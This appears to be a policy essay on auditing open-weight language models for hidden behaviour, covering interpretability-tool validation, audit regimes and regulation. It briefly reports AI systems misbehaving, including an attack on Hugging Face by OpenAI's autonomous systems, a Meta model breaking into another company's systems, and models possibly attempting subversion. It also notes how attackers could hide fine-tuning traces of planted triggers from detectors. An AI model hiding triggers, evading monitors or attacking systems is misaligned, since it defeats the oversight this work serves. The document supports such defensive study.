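Auditors could tolerate a fair number of wrong answers if they knew which ones to distrust. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in its answers. They used the secret-word game, with four oracles that were right between 17% and 65% of the time.

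Asking the oracle how confident it was didn't work. In one pair of examples, it gave 100% for both the right answer and the wrong one. Asking the original question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor could list the 20 possible words in advance, scoring each word directly worked best, and on some oracles more than doubled accuracy. The similar agreement filter in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which kept only words that at least eight of ten answers agreed on, raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items.

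Repetition removes random errors but not consistent ones, so an oracle that reports the same invented fact every time would pass. An auditor of a new release also rarely has a list of 20 possible secrets that is sure to contain the real one.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, propose making text inversion an explicit intermediate step. One model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate frozen model answers questions using only that reconstruction. The auditor can compare the reconstruction with the original text to see where an error arose. However, this seems to limit the method to what a text can express, which may exclude a motive that the audited model never wrote down.

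### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

A tool's measured detection rate is only as reliable as the test models used to measure it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned from seven base models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to have a known quirk. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, and converted the averages into words. These words often revealed the quirk, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, one of the words was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data.

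An investigator based on GPT-5 was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning when it had these results as when it could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every training example for such a model concerns the same subject, so the model learns a slight bias towards that subject whatever the input. When they mixed unrelated text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. A real developer's training covers thousands of subjects, so a behaviour acquired there may leave no such trace. An attacker who had read the paper could also mix in unrelated data to hide the trace.

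This may explain why oracles did well on planted quirks and badly elsewhere. Jakkli and colleagues added a faint pirate persona to a target model's activations and found that an oracle could detect it before it was visible in the target's writing. Narrow fine-tuning makes a similar constant addition to a model's activations. This explanation would also fit AuditBench, where the tools have generally done worse on models trained on an equal mix of quirky and ordinary conversations.

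Planted behaviours still work well for rejecting tools, because a tool that can't find an easy one is unlikely to find a hard one. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a tool works, unless the builders of the test models have tried to remove the traces left by planting the behaviour.

### A validation scheme

Most of the faults described above have a known check, and regulators could combine these checks into one test that every tool has to pass. A reasonable version would have seven parts:

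1. An independent body builds a panel of at least 300 clean models and 100 altered ones for each kind of behaviour that the tool is supposed to find. A hundred altered models are enough to measure a detection rate of 90% to within about six points.
2. The models come from several families, with unrelated data mixed into the training. Some of the behaviours are unlike any that the tool's developers have published or trained on.
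3. The clean models include harmless fine-tunes, because a tool that flags every fine-tuned model would otherwise score well.
4. The developers freeze the tool, its questions and its threshold before they receive the panel. They don't know how many of the models are altered.
5. The tool also runs with no activations, and with activations from the wrong model. Its score counts only to the extent that it beats both.
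6. The body publishes the number of errors of each kind, broken down by behaviour and model family.
7. A second team repeats the test with new models, since developers will tune their tools to any panel they have seen.

A model can be called "clean" only in the sense that nobody planted a fault in it. It may still have picked one up by accident, so testers should investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it against the tool.

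Passing the panel on one model doesn't guarantee that a tool will work on the next. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the right word 6% of the time when it read activations from halfway through the target model, and 41% of the time when it read them from three quarters of the way through. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, they had kept the halfway point. An auditor who reused that setting on the larger model would have had a nearly useless tool that still produced fluent answers.

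Ideally, the auditor would test the tool on 300 clean copies of each new base model. That is affordable for a small model but probably not for one with a trillion parameters. If the auditor tested 50 clean copies and the tool flagged none, the auditor could put the tool's false-positive rate for that model below about 6%. That is enough to catch a tool that has broken down completely, but not enough to support wide screening.

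Each finding needs its own evidence, preferably from an experiment that changes the supposed cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and steered the model with the difference, as they had with the rabbit and the mouse. The model gave odd answers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, so it was probably using what the descriptions had identified.

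The same experiment shows why others must be able to repeat a finding. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public service. With an open-weight model, a second auditor can run the same file with the same settings and check whether an effect is this fragile. Replication has already changed conclusions about these tools. When Lek and colleagues reran the original work, they confirmed that the descriptions are informative, but found that unsupported claims increased where the original work had found them steady.

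### What laboratory testing can teach

Medical and chemical laboratories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare its performance with that of other laboratories. An accreditation body then inspects the laboratory.

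The comparison is often a proficiency test, in which an outside organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and scores their answers. US rules for medical laboratories typically require five samples three times a year, with at least 80% of the answers correct. Staff must treat the samples like those of ordinary patients and may not send them to another laboratory. Audit firms could receive disguised test models under the same rules, mixed in with their normal work.

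Five samples would be too few here, because an auditor who tossed a coin to decide whether each of five models had a planted behaviour would get at least four right about 19% of the time. The laboratory rules work partly because other studies have already shown that the method is sound, so the samples are only needed to check whether a particular laboratory applies it properly. The methods behind audit tools haven't been shown to be sound yet. If every firm used the same oracle with the same blind spot, they would all reach the same wrong answer.

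Blood chemistry also stays the same from year to year and doesn't adapt to the test. New model architectures appear every few months, and developers can train a model against any tool they can download. Accreditation for AI auditors would therefore have to cover particular combinations of tool, model family and behaviour, and expire after a short time.

### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

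In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic, which developed natural language autoencoders, was shifting its interpretability work towards uses that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already bases monitors for its own models on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

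The judgement carries weight because Anthropic has strong reasons to want the tools to work. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. Anthropic can also check what a tool suggests against its own training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 was answering English messages in Russian, and Anthropic's autoencoder suggested that this was because the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team searched the training data and found faulty examples that explained the behaviour. An outsider usually could not have checked the suggestion this way.

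The UK AI Security Institute takes a similar view of the wider field. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new, and their effectiveness and limits as still poorly understood.

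## What existing outside audits of algorithms and AI show

Even a fully validated tool would help only if somebody commissioned an audit and acted on the result. Raji and colleagues argue that audits tend to fail at these steps, and many of the practitioners Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had similar complaints. Outsiders already audit hiring software, social media platforms and closed AI models, and those audits give some evidence on whether institutions or inadequate tools are holding auditors back.

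### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

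The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people in each race or gender category, then divides each rate by the highest one (*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the software. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

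Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to a count that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. That doesn't prove the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer who posted nothing may not use such software, or may have concluded that a human makes the real decision, and outsiders can't tell which.

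In December 2025, almost two and a half years after New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, took effect, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of it. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the Comptroller examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department has since agreed to adopt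 most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Better tools would not have helped much, because automation makes audits cheaper for employers who want them but does not get other employers to commission them. Other problems also remained when the auditing company Eticas built software to automate these audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes them, including unreliable data and doubts about the metrics and about which demographic groups an audit should include.

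New York is strong evidence for the institutional view, but it is an easy case because the measurement is a division that anyone can check. Auditors looking for a hidden trigger in a language model have no such formula.

### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, but the Act restricts its choice. For example, the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

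The auditors get far better access than New York's do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, note that this access includes source code and all the data relevant to the audit. The auditor must give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If it is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to say how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or to justify not following them. The platform then publishes the report, but may remove confidential information first.

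On paper, the Act therefore provides a mandate, funding, access and a duty to respond. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and it is hard to trace any major change to them. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, but it had opened that investigation in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before any audit report was public. The Commission has its own investigators and evidently didn't need an auditor's report to act. One fine is weak evidence, though, and the audits may have led to repairs that outsiders never hear about.

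The Act also leaves auditors to make difficult judgements, such as whether a platform has done enough to reduce "systemic risks", and two competent firms could easily disagree. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* finds that both American and European laws are often vague about what auditing an AI system means.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside evaluators could publish freely about models already on the market but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models.

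In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed public alarm about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Anthropic made a similar pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

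On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. They include METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do and how risky they are, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
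| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; one public report |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse the model's internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI chose all four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also review selected tests and a large number of past transcripts.

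Of the four, only Goodfire centres its assessment on internal tools, which makes its role the most relevant here. Its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, so the public may learn less from this assessment than from the other three, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

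Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, which gives them more freedom than OpenAI's 2025 terms did. OpenAI can still ask them to remove confidential information. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

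Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access or redactions. Both organisations can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor had looked for a problem and found none or had been unable to look.

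Critics said the access fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

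In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions during talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

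The two companies' statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope. The November announcement had promised Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and data for the first stage, which gave OpenAI considerable discretion over what to share. But the scope Meinke described wouldn't be enough for the assessment Apollo had planned, because one of the four claims Apollo set out to test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records from part of one training run can't establish that.

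As of December 5, Apollo had published neither of its reports and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun, so it is too early to say what the programme will find or change. Outside evaluators can have influence without formal power. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation.

The OpenAI case also supports the institutional view. The dispute is about permission and scope, so better tools for Apollo would not settle it. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but not yet feasible. OpenAI arranged a limited form of it about two months after Altman's promise, which suggests that developers' unwillingness had been a large part of the obstacle.

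### Shared tests of behaviour

The survey by Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors lack tools for communicating their results and for the early work of discovering which systems are harming people. New York's enforcement broke down at that early stage because the city didn't know who was using the software.

Since that survey, developers have mostly added to the measurement tools. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, lets anyone write a test once and run it on many models. Petri, the automated tester used in *AuditBench*, runs on Inspect. *SimpleAudit* is a smaller tool that the Norwegian research organisations Simula and SimulaMet developed with the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

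SimpleAudit uses one language model to play a user and try to draw unsafe answers from the target model, normally over five turns. A second model judges each conversation on a five-step scale from "pass" to "critical", and the software converts the verdicts into a score out of 100. The built-in scenarios include medical emergencies, prescriptions and questions that young Norwegians have asked about their wellbeing. Specialists at the health directorate helped shape the grading criteria for advice on sexual health. A hospital or public agency can run everything on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send prompts or transcripts to anyone else. With OpenAI models as both target and judge, eight scenarios cost about $1–2.

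The developers also tried to validate the tool in languages and fields where nobody has an answer key. They made three checks, which they describe in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026):

- **Safe and unsafe targets should get different scores.** The AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for the combinations of judge and questioner that the developers considered reliable.
- **The score should depend mainly on the target.** About 52% of the variation in scores came from which model was under test.
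- **Repeated runs should agree.** After ten runs, the score settled to within about one point.

These results are useful, but the developers tested their own tool, and almost half of the variation came from something other than the target. If the questioner is too strong, even safe models score near the bottom, and the differences between models disappear. The developers therefore recommend SimpleAudit for comparing models with one another, and advise users to report the judge, the questioner and the uncertainty along with the score.

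Petri also passes the three checks. It rates conversations on 38 dimensions and lets the user decide which ones matter, which makes it better than SimpleAudit for discovering unexpected problems, but it uses about 1.7 times as many tokens per run. SimpleAudit is designed for comparing scores, so it fixes the scenarios, models and number of runs in advance.

*When No Benchmark Exists* applies SimpleAudit to a Norwegian public-sector purchase, comparing Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3. Both are open-weight, so a buyer doesn't need either developer's permission to test them or publish the scores. The buyer can also act on the scores by choosing the model that does better. These conditions avoid many of the difficulties in New York and at OpenAI, but only for behaviour that appears in the test conversations.

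### Automated file scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face already scans new uploads in bulk for malicious code, but these scans don't test the models for bad behaviour. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries out those instructions when someone loads the file, so an attacker can add one that, for example, connects the user's computer to the attacker's server. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on uploaded files and lists the functions that a pickle file would call. It also shows results from outside security companies. One of them, Protect AI, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned more than four million model versions and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in about 51,700 models.

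The scanners do miss some malicious models. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the site that contained malicious code but had no warning. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and deliberately broken the pickle data just after the harmful instructions. Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error at the broken data. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so it would have run the harmful ones before reaching the break. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them, and the scanner's developers fixed the flaw.

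A bigger limitation is that these scanners don't test how a model behaves. Most new releases use safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and basic information about them, so loading the file can't run hidden code. A language model in that format with a hidden trigger would pass a malware scan, because the trigger is in the weights, where a scanner for malicious code wouldn't recognise it.

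In this case, Hugging Face's process for checking models works better than the tools it uses. Hugging Face can scan an upload without the developer's permission. It checks files by default, shows users warnings and can take a model down. If someone built a reliable scanner for hidden behaviour, Hugging Face would be an obvious place to run it. But the site has well over a million models, so even a 1% false alarm rate would put wrong warnings on more than 10,000 of them.

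The claim that institutions are the bottleneck therefore holds for New York's hiring law and OpenAI's assessors, but not for hidden behaviour in models on Hugging Face. A capable institution already exists there, but it lacks a good enough tool.

### What public weights change

Most of the matters in dispute at OpenAI do not arise when a model's weights are public. An auditor of Kimi or Qwen can choose its own staff, run any test on the released model and publish the results without giving the developer a chance to remove evidence.

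But the auditor still has only the released model. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models show how far that goes:

| Claim Apollo set out to test | Could an auditor test it with public weights alone? |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | No, because this requires training data and records |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Yes, for the released version |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | No, because this requires the developer's logs |
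| Safeguards would detect reasoning about subversion | Partly: the auditor can study the model's reasoning but not the developer's monitors |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use, as on the model itself. It also argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

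**Funding.** Employers or their vendors pay for audits in New York, and platforms pay in the EU. Nobody is required to pay for an audit of an open-weight model. The developer may be abroad and earn little from the release, while each deployer would rather someone else paid. Apollo's team at OpenAI amounts to two person-years, or about $400,000 at $200,000 per specialist. The same effort on 30 major releases a year would cost $12 million, far more than the chips for any internal tool. A lighter audit would cost less, and a shared tool could save some labour, but someone would still have to pay the specialists who check the tool's findings.

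Anyone may examine a model whose weights are public, but no one is required to. The weights also don't show which companies have built products on them. A regulator that wanted deployers to use only audited models would face New York's problem, because a company can use a downloaded model without telling anyone.

**Standards.** New York at least specified a number for auditors to calculate. No comparable standard exists for hidden behaviour, and public weights don't determine what counts as a pass. Two auditors with the same weights could therefore use different tools, ask different questions and both call the model "audited". Tlaie and Farrell found no universally recognised standard for outside evaluations of general-purpose models, and OpenAI's reply to its critics shows that the gap remains for embedded assessments.

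**Follow-up.** Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Auditors of an open-weight model have even less influence over the developer, who never had to agree to anything. They also can't rely on OpenAI's arrangement of fixing a problem before the report comes out, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. A report that reveals a hidden trigger therefore also shows attackers how to use it on those copies.

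## Who could require, run or act on an audit of an open-weight model

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the US federal government requires anyone to examine an open-weight model's internals before its developer publishes it. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models whether or not they publish the weights. The main US programmes are voluntary, and the one that tests models before release apparently excludes open-weight models. Platforms, buyers and researchers can already act on any published weights, though they can't make the developer respond.

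### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers have only the copyright and training-data duties. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

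Developers lose this exemption if their model has "systemic risk", which means roughly that it is among the most capable models and could cause harm across the EU. Article 55 requires them to test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require the tests to examine weights or activations.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per active weight per training token. Moonshot AI's technical report for Kimi K2 (2025) describes a model with a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

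6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

One of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 used less than a third of the threshold for training compute. Later Kimi models may have used far more, but outsiders can't determine a model's training compute from its weights, so the Commission depends on developers to report it. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access, including to source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of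 its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay doesn't give developers of open-weight models more time to meet the separate duties on general-purpose models.

An outside finding could prompt an Article 92 evaluation, because the Act lets a panel of scientists alert the AI Office to a risk. A flag from an activation oracle alone would be unlikely to count as a substantiated concern, because these tools are often wrong. A trigger that anyone can reproduce on the published file would be much harder to dismiss.

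The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't say what this means in practice, and proposes three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Auditors of an open-weight model get the highest level of access to the model but often close to the lowest level of information, so an open-weight release fits neither level. They also have plenty of time, whereas evaluators of closed models often have only days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

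Enforcement against a foreign developer will be difficult. The Act covers any developer who puts a model on the EU market, but Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, even though Europeans can still download the files.

### The US framework and accord

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out using the framework to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that together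 these steps amount to licensing without a law authorizing it.

The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry U.S. officials most. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August they were considering adding open-weight models.

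The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) agreed to put controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee oversee it all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

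Several signatories have published open-weight models, including OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Google (Gemma). But the accord's auditors will assess a company's controls rather than examine a particular set of weights. Some of those controls, such as monitoring a model in use, don't work on a copy that someone else has downloaded. Moonshot AI and Amazon, which made the leading Chinese and American open-weight models of late 2026, did not sign.

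State laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it doesn't require an outside evaluation. Kimi K2 is also well below the threshold, at about 3% of it by the estimate above. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

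### Whether US reviews should cover open-weight models

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that publishing the weights is a business decision and shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt that version from the same testing.

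Reviewers can strip out a model's safeguards before they test it, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. This is a better reply than MacCarthy's to the common objection that the review would be pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. They can, but this is a good deal harder when the developer controls the servers and can cut users off.

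Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on published weights, but a ban would probably work against ordinary companies. MacCarthy says that people would still need a platform like Hugging Face to get the file, or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and US law reaches all of these. A ban would do less against a determined attacker, who could download the file from a Chinese platform or copy it from someone who already has it, and run a small enough model on a few machines of their own. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

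In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, compared restricting open weights, monitoring them and promoting them, and recommended monitoring. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that restrictions could slow research on safety and interpretability, and would achieve little if other countries didn't follow. It also records a dispute over whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. Industry is still lobbying for openness. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to these models.

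Most of these drawbacks come from a power to block releases. A government that reviewed published models and only reported what it found would avoid those drawbacks, and it wouldn't need the developer's consent.

### The Paris Call and China's rules

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. It promises outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and China, the US, Google and Meta didn't sign. It therefore does little to get the leading Chinese open-weight models tested.

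China's rules have other aims. Since 2023, companies offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment, which covers political content among other things. A model could pass partly because of censorship that a foreign auditor would report as a fault. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Depending on the final version, some developers may need Beijing's approval before publishing weights, but foreign users would have no right to see what officials checked.

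### Government test institutes

CAISI, the US government's testing body, needs agreements with developers to test closed models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). It needs no agreement to test open-weight models, and has already tested DeepSeek's and Kimi. Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute can order a developer to change anything, but other agencies and buyers read their results.

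The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which gives test institutes a reason to examine the models' internals. This is the best argument for internal tools, although the tools available in late 2026 may not detect such differences either. A test institute could do more than most other auditors to improve them. It has a steady budget and no model to sell, so it could maintain the panel of clean and altered test models that validation requires, and lend it to everyone else.

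### Platforms and cloud companies

If Hugging Face had a reliable internal audit tool, it could show the results on each model's page, as it does with malware scans, and warn people who download versions that other users made from a flawed model. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but relies on them to do so correctly.

A cloud company can remove a model from the catalogue it offers customers. It is less able to act when a customer rents a bare machine and loads the model from a private file, because finding the model would mean inspecting the customer's data.

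### Buyers, deployers and researchers

Public buyers can refuse a product for almost any reason, so they can act on weaker evidence than a regulator can. So far, US policy has mostly relied on the developer's nationality. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American models instead of a general ban. A nationality rule is easy to apply and requires no audit, but it excludes safe Chinese models along with unsafe ones and can miss an American product built on a Chinese model. A buyer could instead require suppliers to name every model in a product and provide an audit of each, which would create some of the missing demand for audits.

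Suppliers don't always disclose this. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and a section of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". Its report examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

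Deployers such as these know which version of the model they run, how they have fine-tuned or compressed it, and what instructions they give it. No outside auditor knows these things, so deployers are best placed to audit the model their customers use. An internal tool would help them most when the file comes from an unknown uploader and they have no time to test it at length.

Independent researchers can download a model, examine it and publish the results, unless its licence forbids this. They can't compel anyone to act, but all the other actors can use their findings. Internal tools also let them look for the cause of odd behaviour in an open-weight model, which they usually have to leave to the developer when a model is closed.

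### Which copies a finding covers

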